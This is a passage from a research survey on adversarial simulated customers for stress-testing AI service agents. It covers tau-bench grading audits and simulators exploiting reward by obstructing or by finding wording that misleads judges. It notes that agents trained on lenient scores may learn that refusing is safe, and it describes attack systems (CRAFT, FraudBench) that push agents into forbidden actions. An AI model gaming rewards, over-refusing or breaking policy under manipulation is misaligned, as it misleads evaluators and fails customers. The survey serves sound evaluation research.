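Most measurements of looping come from agents working with software or with each other, and the rates vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' tests on programming-style tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57% when the software summarised the older parts. Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one, although harder tasks may cause both loops and failures. In TIDE, loops took up 63% of the actions of Mistral-7B, an old, small model, in one puzzle game, but almost none of the actions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in any of five environments.

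MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, sorts 1,642 recorded runs into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 15.7% for repeated steps, 12.4% for not recognising when to stop and 6.2% for stopping too early. These figures may not apply to customer service, because the agents in these teams share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition in MAST's sense does not arise when each agent has its own context, as a customer and an agent do.

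Repetition alone is also a poor sign of failure. In Think Locally, Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A verifier that penalised every repeated step would penalise many successful runs. The definition above avoids this by requiring that nothing has changed.

Even fairly strong models can deadlock when each waits for the others. *DPBench* (2026) had five copies of a model share a limited number of forks, with each copy needing two at once. When the copies took turns and could not communicate, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of 20 episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25%, mainly because they waited too often. The closest evidence from customer service comes from Cao and colleagues' tau-bench runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.89 for efficiency in the retail domain but 0.76 in the airline domain because it repeated identical calls.

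### A loop caused by the environment

Sometimes a loop comes from the program's code rather than the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examined 6,549 agent projects and found 68 cases, in 47 of them, where the code could keep calling a model or tool without a firm limit.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more frequent problem in a training run. The agent had to write a Python function from an incomplete description and could ask a simulated colleague for the missing details. The environment required a minimum number of questions, but its counter skipped any turn in which the agent both asked and answered a question. As a result, 41% of episodes deadlocked, presumably because the environment was waiting for a question the agent had already asked. The supervising program that adjusts training in EAU diagnosed the deadlock from the recorded conversations, and a code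 change fixed the counter.

A simulator rewarded for loops could have exploited this error simply by giving partial answers that led the agent to propose something and ask a question in the same message. Training the agent on those failures might then have taught it to put questions and answers in separate messages, which would raise its score without helping a real colleague. Before blaming the agent, developers can run the same task with a scripted agent that they know behaves correctly. If the scripted agent also gets stuck, the fault is in the environment.

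### Audits of tau-bench

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran tau-bench with an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they cite for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database stays the same whether the agent looks up the ticket and refuses, as it should, or never replies. Because the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, its pass^k is 38% for every k. An agent that sent the customer all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks, because its output also contained some of the required phrases.

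Zhang and colleagues later checked 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. They took each task's correct sequence of actions and made near-misses by deleting one step or slightly changing one value. The verifier worked properly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected only 53% of near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, all in the airline domain, an agent that did nothing passed the database check, and on 23 of those it received full marks. The verifier accepted every harmless variation they tried, such as an extra lookup.

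In all of these errors, the benchmark is too lenient. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found tasks where it is too strict, because the rules support more than one answer and the benchmark accepts only one. For example, the airline's rules do not specify whether an agent may cancel and rebook a basic economy flight to get around the ban on changing it, as the agent in the opening example offered to do. Some models use this workaround and others refuse, and both choices are defensible.

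Another unclear rule, quoted in *PolicyBank* (2026), lets the agent offer a certificate as compensation to a customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Most agents treat the second part as a condition, but it isn't one in the expected answers. In one affected task, three models failed all 12 of their combined attempts.

Cao found such ambiguities in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Average success was 37% on those tasks and 51% on the rest, and GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, had the largest drop. The retail rules also have gaps, but the retail tools block the disputed actions. A later release, τ³-bench, revised the instructions and expected answers for 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven ambiguous ones, but left the rules unchanged. To pass, an agent must now use a certain workaround in one task and refuse it in another.

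### What a simulator would learn from these errors

When lenient grading passes a conversation that should fail, the simulator gets no reward for finding the failure. For example, if an agent can pass a task by doing nothing, the simulator can win only by getting it to change something it should have left alone. The simulator would learn to provoke such changes, but it would get no reward when the agent ignored the customer or misinformed her. An agent trained on the same score could learn that refusing is usually safe.

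Strict errors reward the simulator for failures that never happened. The simulator would learn to steer customers towards cancelling and rebooking wherever the expected answer is the one the agent tends not to choose. A simulator assigned the task that every attempt failed would learn nothing from it, because every conversation earns the same reward, but a simulator that could choose its own tasks would keep choosing that one.

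A judge model's random mistakes also matter more when a simulator searches for them. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct conversations. If the simulator tries 20 conversations with an agent that makes no mistakes, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Judging each reported failure a second time removes many of these errors, but not those caused by wording that reliably misleads the judge. Such wording works repeatedly, so the simulator is likely to find it. Cao and colleagues measured the 94% to 95% accuracy with ordinary simulated customers, and it would probably be lower with customers selected for producing failure verdicts.

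Final-state checks are therefore harder to manipulate with words and take much less computation than judge models, which cover more kinds of failure but need an extra reading of every conversation. It makes sense to use the database check wherever it can settle the outcome and a judge for the rest, which is close to the rule Zhang and colleagues adopted for their generated verifiers. But the database check should not always take precedence. Cao and colleagues found tasks where a written criterion correctly accepted an alternative solution that the database check rejected, because the benchmark's designers had recorded only one acceptable final state.

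A database check can also give the wrong result if the conversation ends too early. Cao and colleagues saw the simulated customer occasionally confirm an action and end the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. In their tests this led to accidental successes, but a simulator rewarded for agent failures could cause false ones by approving a legitimate change and leaving before the agent could make it.

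## Keeping the simulated user plausible

A simulator rewarded only when the agent fails can withhold the booking number, change its goal halfway through or reject every offer. A human employee could not help such a customer either, so developers learn nothing from these failures about how to improve the agent.

### Why an unconstrained simulator learns to obstruct

Suppose the airline agent wrongly cancels the ticket in 30% of conversations where the customer gives her reason, a moved meeting, only when she confirms. It also fails in 10% of ordinary conversations and in every conversation where the customer won't give her booking number. The table shows 1,000 rollouts from the start of training, with a reward of 1 for each failure.

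| Simulator's behaviour | Rollouts | Failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reason late | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Withholds the booking number | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Behaves normally | 960 | 96 | 0.1 |

The average reward over all the rollouts is 0.122. Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with the average and strengthens a behaviour in proportion to the difference. Withholding the number scores 0.878 above the average and giving the reason late scores 0.178 above it, so training strengthens withholding about five times as much as giving the reason late. The average rises as withholding becomes more common. Once it passes 0.3, giving the reason late scores below average, and training starts to remove the behaviour that exposed the real fault.

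If the developers give the reward only when a check finds the conversation valid, the check has to catch more than 70% of the withheld numbers. If it catches only 60%, withholding still earns an average reward of 0.4. The check must also become more accurate as the agent improves. Once the agent's worst real weakness shows in only 2% of attempts, the check has to catch more than 98%.

StressSim instead subtracts 5 points for an invalid conversation. With a penalty that large, catching 15% of the withheld numbers would be enough to deter the simulator from withholding them. But if the check also wrongly rejects one in ten conversations where the reason comes late, their average reward falls from 0.3 to −0.2, and the simulator gets a higher reward by behaving normally.

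### Ordinary simulators already break their instructions

The simulator can model its tricks on mistakes that language models already make when they play customers. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared every customer message in 50 tau-bench airline conversations with the customer's instructions. GPT-4o, which played the customer, broke the instructions in 11 of the 50 conversations (22%) by being too proactive, contradicting them, leaving out details or misreading them. These mistakes did not always make the agent fail.

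*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mistakes that two small models made as user simulators in about 50 conversations. The most common kind, at 33%, was confusion about the goal, such as asking to return two items when the instructions were to return one and exchange the other. In another 23%, the simulator contradicted its instructions, for example by inventing credit card details the customer was not supposed to have. In 21%, it ended the conversation too early or kept going until the turn limit. Any of these mistakes can leave the database in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as the agent's failure. Rewarding the simulator for agent failures would therefore make them more frequent.

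Simulators also make mistakes that help the agent. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check whether the simulator had behaved properly in conversations where the agent succeeded. With five existing simulator designs, the simulator had broken at least one criterion in 48% to 61% of these conversations. Often it had revealed information too early or given in when the agent struggled. These rates are much higher than Kim and colleagues' 22%, but the judge applied twelve criteria, including some about format, so the figures are not directly comparable. Rewarding the simulator when the agent fails would discourage mistakes that help the agent, but it would also encourage mistakes that make the agent fail.

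### Tracking the customer's goal

One remedy is to record the simulated customer's progress towards her goal after every turn. Mehri and colleagues use a language model to split her instructions into parts of five kinds. In the airline example, these might be a fact about the customer (she has travel insurance), a rule for her behaviour (she reveals little about herself), an objective (she wants to fly a day later), a requirement (she needs to take a bag) and a preference (she likes morning flights).

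A judge model then updates the status of each part. Facts and behaviour rules start as "aligned" and switch permanently to "misaligned" if the simulator contradicts them. Preferences become "aligned" once the simulator expresses them. Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can become "complete", or "attempted" if the customer did enough but something outside her control, such as a mistake by the agent, stopped her.

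Mehri and colleagues built the tracker to make simulators more faithful, but it would also work in an adversarial reward. If the customer asks for the change and gives her booking number, but the agent wrongly refuses, the tracker marks the objective "attempted". If she never gives the number, the objective stays "incomplete". Developers could reward a failure only when the simulator had at least attempted every objective and contradicted nothing.

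The difficulty is that the judge model is sometimes wrong. Ten people tracked 30 conversations by hand and agreed with it on 86% of the statuses overall, but on only 73% of those for behaviour rules. Simulators also follow behaviour rules least reliably. Mehri and colleagues showed one small model its progress before each reply, then trained it to imitate good examples, and finally rewarded it for staying on track. In the airline domain, its average success across the five kinds rose from 82% to 91%, but its success with behaviour rules reached only 62%, and in retail only 47%. A simulator searching for failures would probably exploit these rules, because it breaks them easily and the judge model often misses or misreads whether it has followed them.

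ARGUS keeps the goal in a data structure outside the language model. At the start, a parser turns the instructions into a customer profile and a stack of tasks, with the current task on top. On each turn, the simulator updates the stack before writing a message, using four operations: push adds a task, pop removes a finished one, modify changes a waiting one, and wait leaves everything as it is. If the agent asks for the booking number, the simulator pushes "give the number" above "move the flight" and pops it after answering. If the agent refuses to move the flight, a condition in the instructions can modify the waiting task to "cancel and rebook".

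With ARGUS, the simulator broke a constraint in 22% of retail conversations, compared with 39% to 47% with the other designs. The share of agent successes that involved a misbehaving simulator fell to 34%. When a large Qwen3 model played the customer, ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 50% to 64% in retail but lowered it from 47% to 42% in the airline domain. The ordinary simulator's mistakes had probably caused more failures than they hid in retail, while the opposite was true in the airline domain.

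ARGUS does not check its own updates, so an error in reading the goal can carry through to the messages. It also needs a goal that divides into tasks, which an airline customer usually has but a person talking to a mental health chatbot may not.

### Limits on how the customer behaves

A simulated customer can complete every part of her goal and still behave absurdly, for instance by giving her booking number one digit per message. To prevent this, developers can have a model judge each message for plausibility. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they trained small versions of ARGUS. A judge model scored every step on soundness, faithfulness and adherence, and the reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so a high faithfulness score could not make up for a zero on soundness. MASP, which trains the simulator and the agent together,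 rewards the simulator for rational behaviour.

A judge that checks the simulated user's messages one at a time can miss implausible patterns across them. Anyone might misremember a card number once, but few people would get a different detail wrong in every message. The judge needs the whole conversation and data on how often real customers make such mistakes.

Another remedy is to penalise the simulator for departing from a reference model that imitates real users. Suppose the reference model produces a behaviour with probability p_ref, and the behaviour earns an average reward r. Under the usual form of the penalty, the best simulator produces the behaviour with a probability proportional to

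p_ref × exp(r / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. This discourages gibberish and private codes, which real users almost never produce. It does much less against obstruction, because real customers do sometimes fail to give their booking number.

Suppose that real customers in the earlier example withhold the number in 2% of conversations and give the reason late in another 2%. A simulator trained with β = 0.2 would withhold the number in 64% of conversations and give the reason late in 1.9%, slightly less often than before training. A stronger penalty reduces the obstruction, but no value of β makes the simulator favour the behaviour that exposes the real fault. Both behaviours are equally rare among real customers, and obstruction gets a higher reward. The penalty therefore has to be combined with a check of the goal.

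Developers can also restrict the adversary to choosing the starting conditions, as a training system called SEAD does. In the airline example, the adversary might choose the fare, the insurance and the customer's mood, while a frozen simulator writes the messages. The adversary then can't change the goal or start withholding information mid-conversation. It also can't time a remark to make the agent fail, unless the starting instructions include the timing. But it can still choose goals that confuse the frozen simulator, such as a return combined with an exchange, or tasks whose expected answer is wrong.

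### Training against a detector of simulated users

All these remedies require someone to describe or model plausible behaviour. A simulator can instead train against a detector, such as UserLM-2.0's discriminator, which learns from examples how simulated users differ from real ones.

*Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation* (Keizer, Dockes and colleagues, 2023) tried this with a small neural network and recorded conversations about finding a restaurant. The simulator produced abstract moves, such as asking for an address, instead of sentences. The detector estimated whether each move came from a person, and this estimate was the simulator's reward. The researchers trained agents with several simulators and tested every agent against every simulator. Agents trained with the best simulator that learned from the detector succeeded 82.9% of the time,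 compared with 74.6% for agents trained with the best simulator that only imitated the recordings.

Most of this gain came from tests against one rule-based simulator, which could get stuck in a loop. Against the neural simulators, the difference was less than one percentage point. People also held about 600 conversations with the agents. They said they got all the information they wanted in 88.2% of conversations with agents from the detector-trained simulator and 86.6% with agents from the imitating one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

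Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, applied the idea to a large language model and a mental health chatbot called Ash. They first trained the model to imitate users in up to 160,000 real sessions, then repeated the following steps three times:

1. The simulator talks to the chatbot, and a new detector learns to distinguish these sessions from real ones.
2. After each user message, the detector estimates the probability p that the user is real. The message's reward is the change in log(p / (1 − p)). A message that lowers p from 50% to 20% scores −1.39.
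3. At the two worst messages in a session, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the researchers pair the best with the worst. They keep the pair only if one has a positive reward and the other a negative one.
4. The simulator trains on these pairs to make the better message more probable than the worse one, a method called direct preference optimisation.

The pairs are fixed before each update, so the simulator cannot keep adjusting to the detector's weaknesses during it. After three rounds, team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55% of the time (guessing would give 50%), down from 67%. The detectors still did better than people. After ten turns, the correlation between the detectors' answers and the truth was 0.34, down from 0.80.

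Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could predict how often chatbots fail. They compared failure rates in simulated and real sessions for 14 chatbot configurations. The correlation was 0.53 for the simulator that only imitated users, 0.82 after two rounds of detector training and 0.78 after three. GPT-5 counted the failures in both kinds of session, and a human annotator agreed with only 45% of the failures it flagged. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect biases in GPT-5's judgments that affect both counts.

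They then replayed an A/B test in which some real users had talked to the original chatbot and others to a version trained further on failures the simulator had produced. The extra training was meant to make failures rarer. The table gives the share of chatbot messages with a failure.

| Chatbot | Simulated users, before → after | Real users, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
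| Model B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| Model C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The simulation correctly indicated that the training had not worked. It predicted a statistically significant rise in the rate for all three models, but with real users only Model A's rise was significant, and Model C's rate fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent, which overstates the agreement for Model C. They ran this replay with the simulator from before the detector training, so the result is stronger evidence for imitating real users than for DIAL.

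UserLM-2.0, the simulator in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, combines a detector with a check of the goal. It started by imitating people's messages to chatbots and then trained with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if the detector gives a probability above 0.5 that the user is real. Termination adds 0.2 for ending at the right time and subtracts 0.2 for ending too early. The simulator gets only a rough version of the goal while the coverage judge gets the details, so paraphrasing the instructions adds little to the coverage score.

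The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they kept it fixed, the simulator earned the full naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. They also tried replacing the detector with a judge model. In the table, a conversation passes as natural if at least one of three detectors rates it as probably human. It is valid if it also covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and has a quality score of 1.

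| Naturalness reward | Passes as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Judge compares with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Judge scores from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Detector trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Using a fixed detector or a judge model to reward naturalness worked worse than using no naturalness reward, which is a strong argument against relying on a judge to keep an adversarial simulator natural. Of the conversations produced by the best earlier simulator, 14.1% were valid, compared with 80.2% of real conversations under the same criteria.

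UserLM-2.0 improved on its starting point mostly by following the goal better. Before reinforcement learning, 68.2% of its conversations already passed as natural. The strictest test used a detector trained on the simulator's own conversations. On that test, the simulator's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 after reinforcement learning, while real users scored 96.4. Its conversations were valid 91% of the time when the goal had one part but only 13% when it had seven, and many airline tasks have several parts. The training conversations did not involve tools or customer records, so the simulator would need further work before it could play an airline customer.

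### The trade-off with coverage

Adding a reward for agent failures to DIAL or UserLM-2.0 would create a conflict, because the simulator would often have to produce unusual behaviour while a detector rewarded it for typical behaviour.

Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. The best possible detector gives a conversation the probability

p_real / (p_real + p_sim)

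of being real, where p_real and p_sim are how often real users and the simulator produce that kind of conversation. If one real customer in 1,000 gives her reason late and the simulator does so in one conversation in five, the detector puts the probability at 0.5%. It rejects the conversation even though a real customer could have had it. With UserLM-2.0's threshold of 0.5, the simulator could give the reason late only as often as real customers do, so it would find the fault no faster than ordinary sampling. The chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour at least once in 100 rollouts is about 10%.

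Training a simulator to imitate recorded users can make rare behaviour even rarer. Zhu and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions made their simulator's vocabulary less varied, because it learned common patterns at the expense of unusual ones. Detector training restored much of the variety. Of the neural simulators Keizer and colleagues tested, the one that trained the best agents matched the recorded users poorly but behaved more variedly. When the simulator imitated the recordings for longer before detector training, it matched them better, but the resulting agents did worse.

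Strict checks can also exclude realistic conversations. Nearly a fifth of the real conversations in the UserLM-2.0 study failed the validity criteria, because the users left out part of the goal or the conversation failed the quality check. Some of these failures may be the judge model's mistakes, but customers do repeat themselves and leave things out, and an agent has to handle that.

Developers can loosen the detector and keep the goal check strict. With an ideal detector, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would let the simulator produce a behaviour up to 19 times as often as real customers do. In the example, the simulator could give the reason late in 1.9% of conversations instead of 0.1%. Real detectors are less precise, so developers would have to tune the threshold by reading the conversations that pass. Changing the threshold doesn't help with behaviour missing from the recordings,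 such as questions about a fare the airline introduced last week. The detector has no real examples of such behaviour for comparison, so developers have to rely on goal tracking and on people who know the customers.

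## Searching for failures in an agent that stays fixed

Developers who want only a test report can leave the agent unchanged. This works even when another company runs the model behind the agent, because the simulator only needs to talk to the agent. A fixed agent also can't develop a private code with the simulator, although the simulator can still find odd wording that the agent misreads. Some of these methods use descriptions of difficult customers that people wrote in advance, and others learn from each failure of one particular agent.

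### Difficult customers written by hand

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines four kinds of difficult customer, drawing on marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations.

| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|
| Requests unavailable services | A language model adds three requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option |
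| Goes off topic | The customer adds unrelated remarks that suit a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them |
| Loses patience | The customer may get angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and each such event makes an outburst more likely |
| Sends incomplete messages | The customer writes a few words in the style of real chatbot users, or sends a message before finishing it |

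A tracker records which facts the customer has given. If a message breaks off partway through a fact, the tracker marks that fact as unsent and the simulator gives it later. The researchers also reran any conversation that left out part of the goal, so the agent always received what it needed.

They tested five models on 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 tau-bench tasks. Off-topic customers lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to a cooperative customer. In MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 77.8% to 57.3% with these customers, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%. Combinations of behaviours were harder to handle. When the customer went off topic and also sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 76.1% of the time. The rate fell only to 87.6% when the simulator's prompt just described both behaviours, probably because the simulator's underlying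 model still acted like a helpful assistant.

When customers requested unavailable services, some agents repeatedly fetched the same tool documentation, and Qwen3-235B more often invented the results of tool calls. With impatient customers, all the agents apologised much more. Each apology used one of the 30 steps the agent had for the task, so the step limit may have caused some of the failures. Shim and colleagues left out eight tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because the agents transferred difficult customers so often that success on those tasks would have meant little.

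Because every agent faces the same four behaviours, developers can compare agents fairly, but only on the weaknesses that those behaviours expose.

### Sampling more varied conversations

*Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* reports a trial of VisionForge, which tests a developer's chatbot with a simulated user. Twelve people with experience writing prompts each built two chatbots, one with VisionForge and one with an ordinary interface where they typed the test messages themselves. One chatbot had to advise prospective graduate students without suggesting that they contact the professor, and the other had to comment on poems without paying compliments.

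With VisionForge, the test conversations covered a median of ten topics for the student adviser and six for the poetry chatbot, compared with four and three in the ordinary interface. The finished chatbots also scored higher in simulated tests of whether they avoided the forbidden behaviour (96 and 93 out of 100, compared with 77 and 44). But the participants thought they had done equally well with both interfaces. They spent longer with VisionForge, a median of 13.5 minutes compared with 9.3, which may explain part of the improvement.

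Sampling finds more failures when the simulated user has a strategy. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) reports 2,394 distinct failing conversations with strategies and 1,084 without in four-hour tests of six models, even though the simulator completed only about half as many valid conversations with strategies. Both versions reached nearly all the clusters of similar conversations (96.9% with strategies and 99.0% without), so the strategies probably produced more examples of failure rather than many new kinds.

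Repeated tests also waste computation on nearly identical openings, in which the customer says hello, gives her name and finds her booking. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, describe DIVERT, which reuses these openings in four steps:

1. DIVERT runs a few ordinary conversations and saves the complete state, including the database, before each customer message.
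2. A language model picks the customer message that would change the agent's behaviour most if the customer had written something else.
3. The model writes three alternatives that should keep the customer's goal, and DIVERT chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original.
4. DIVERT restores the saved state, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue.

In the airline example, DIVERT could keep everything up to the agent's request for confirmation and try a different reply there. If the new reply mentioned the moved meeting, the test would expose the fault without repeating the flight search.

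In the airline domain, with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, six full conversations per task used 1.1 million tokens and found at least one failure in 40 tasks. Two full conversations and four branches per task used 1.0 million tokens and found failures in 43 tasks. Most of the extra coverage came from the new messages. Across three domains, with 12 conversations per task, restarting from the beginning found failures in an average of 78 tasks, branching without new messages in 75, and the complete method, which includes new messages, in 81.

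These counts include conversations in which the simulator made mistakes. A judge model later found that 25.3% of DIVERT's new messages missed the customer's intent, compared with 28.1% of the ordinary simulator's messages. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor did not use this check to exclude failures. In their example, the new message contradicted the airline's records, and the agent cancelled a booking it should have kept. The agent's violation is real, but the simulator was prompted only for variety and wrote something a dishonest customer might write.

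DIVERT alternates between branching from successful conversations and branching from failed ones. This keeps the sample broad but prevents the search from concentrating on an agent's weak points. DIVERT also does not learn which messages cause failures.

### Hostile customers who know the rules

CRAFT, a system by Nakash and colleagues, uses separate modules to read the rules, plan the attack and conduct the conversation. The researchers tested it on 20 airline tasks and 30 retail tasks in which the rules forbid what the customer wants.

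With GPT-4o as both agent and attacker, CRAFT got the agent to take the forbidden action in 70.0% of the airline attempts. The agent also took it in 42.5% of attempts with tau-bench's ordinary, cooperative simulated customer, so the planning added 27.5 percentage points. When the researchers removed the module that reads the rules, CRAFT's rate fell to 55.0%.

The retail tasks tested a single clear rule, which required the agent to authenticate the customer before certain actions. Attacks succeeded much less often on these tasks, with rates from 2.5% against GPT-4o to 31.7% against Qwen2.5. In the airline domain, repeating the relevant rules before each of the agent's replies lowered the attack success rate. But the chance of at least one successful attack in four attempts at a task still averaged more than 80% across the models.

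*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests agents against a similar kind of caller at a bank. Four agents each ran once through 107 handwritten scenarios and behaved safely in 49% to 65% of them. A judge model reads the whole conversation, because something the caller said earlier may rule out a request that would normally be fine. Refusing is not always enough to pass, since an agent may also have to recognise the warning sign, give the right reason when it transfers the caller, and log what it did. Some failures are therefore incomplete procedures rather than successful frauds.

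Neither attacker improves from one attempt to the next. CRAFT adjusts its replies within a conversation but does not use the outcomes of earlier conversations, and each FraudBench caller follows a prepared scenario. These tests also do not measure reliability with legitimate customers, since an agent could be perfectly safe in them by refusing every request.

### How StressSim works

Sharma and colleagues designed StressSim to learn from the failures of one agent on one task while the customer keeps a legitimate goal. The simulator has three parts, all run by the small model gpt-5.4-nano:

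- **Tracker.** It splits the goal into sub-goals and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
- **Planner.** It reads the conversation and the tracker's record and decides what the customer does next: which facts she gives, what she asks, her tone, any mistake she makes, and whether she leaves.
- **Generator.** It turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan, not the conversation.

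The search changes only the planner's instruction. An instruction can make the planner act hurried or give facts one at a time, but it must not contain facts from the task, such as a booking number. This restriction means the search has to find a way of behaving rather than a particular message.

After each conversation, judge models apply the validity test. The customer must have given, confirmed or agreed to every required fact, and the agent must not have supplied any of those facts first. She must also sound natural, not contradict herself, let the task progress, not repeat herself too much and really try to achieve her goal. A conversation is valid (C = 1) only if it passes every check.

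The search tries to maximise StressSim's score, which for m sub-tasks is

R = −(1/m) × ΣS_j − β(1 − C),

where S_j is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants the agent to find a restaurant, book it, find a train and book that, so m = 4. With β = 5, four possible conversations would score as follows.

| Sub-tasks completed | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | −1 |
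| 3 | Yes | −0.75 |
| 1 | Yes | −0.25 |
| 0 | No | −5 |

The search ranks highest the valid conversation in which the agent completed one sub-task. A score for the whole task alone would rate this conversation the same as the one with three completed sub-tasks, because the agent failed the task in both. The partial scores show which instruction came closer to making the agent fail completely.

StressSim looks for better instructions with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the improvements:

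1. A language model writes several versions of a starting instruction.
2. StressSim runs one conversation with each version and scores it.
3. It selects the best valid versions. The language model sees how each conversation went, including the sub-goals the agent failed, and writes new versions.
4. StressSim tests the new versions and keeps the highest scorers from the old and new groups.

The researchers ran four rounds, totaling 20 conversations per task. They tried each version of the instruction in only one conversation, so a mediocre version could win by luck. This makes the search less effective but should not inflate the results, because the researchers then measured the winning instruction over five valid conversations per task.

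### What StressSim found

Sharma and colleagues tested three agents on 50 tasks from each benchmark. They compared StressSim with a standard simulated customer and with their own versions of Shim and colleagues' four difficult customers. The table gives pass^4, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all four attempts. The third column shows the lowest figure from any of the hand-written customers.

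| Benchmark and agent | Standard customer | Most damaging hand-written customer | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ, kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ, gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| Retail, gpt-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Retail, kimi-k2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| Retail, gemini-3.8-flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
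| Airline, gpt-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Airline, kimi-k2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| Airline, gemini-3.8-flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

In a further retail test, StressSim lowered the pass^4 of gpt-5.6-sol, a larger model, from 0.296 to 0.112. Average success fell less, from 48.0% to 33.2% for gpt-5.6-sol and from 58.8% to 38.4% for gemini-3.8-flash. StressSim thus made these agents much less consistent, but they still completed many of the tasks.

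In MultiWOZ, the hand-written customer who requests unavailable services lowered all three agents' success rates more than StressSim did. This may be because that customer adds requests to the original goal, which StressSim's customer must not do. StressSim's search might also have found something as damaging if it had run for longer. Sharma and colleagues point out that the hand-written customer failed the validity test more often, with only 80% and 84% of first attempts valid for two of the agents. That may be a weaker explanation, because 98% were valid for gemini-3.8-flash and the researchers excluded invalid conversations from all the success figures.

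StressSim looks even weaker when measured by average success. In six of the nine combinations of benchmark and agent, at least one hand-written customer lowered average success more than StressSim did. StressSim was clearly best in retail with the two stronger agents. Developers should therefore run the hand-written customers first, since they need no search, and then use StressSim to look for failures they miss.

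The results also contain some noise. When the researchers varied β for one agent in MultiWOZ, pass^4 was 0.340 with β = 2 and 0.420 with β = 10. They interpret this difference as a trade-off between pressure and validity, but it is probably mostly chance. A valid conversation never scores below −1 and an invalid one never scores above −β, so with one conversation per candidate, every β above 1 ranks the candidates in the same order. Gaps of that size elsewhere also deserve caution.

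### How reliable the validity judge was

Two people applied the judge's validity test to 100 conversations. One agreed with the judge's overall verdict on 84 of them and the other on 92. The reported rates imply that the judge accepted 51 conversations, of which one person considered five invalid and the other three. The judge more often rejected conversations that they considered valid, mainly because it decided that the customer had left out a required fact when they thought she had given it.

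If one accepted conversation in ten were invalid and the agent failed in all of those, pass^4 would fall by about a third, because 0.9^4 is 0.66. In retail, pass^4 fell by 69% for gemini-3.8-flash and 62% for gpt-5.6-sol, so errors at this rate could explain only part of the drop. However, the error rate may be higher among the conversations that the search tends to select.

All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they did little intermediate work before each reply. Sharma and colleagues did not test higher settings because of the cost. An agent that reasons for longer might catch some of these mistakes before acting, so the results may overstate how often the same models would fail at full effort. But the simulator also ran at low effort, and a more capable planner might find weaknesses that this one missed.

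### A train question and a cancelled table

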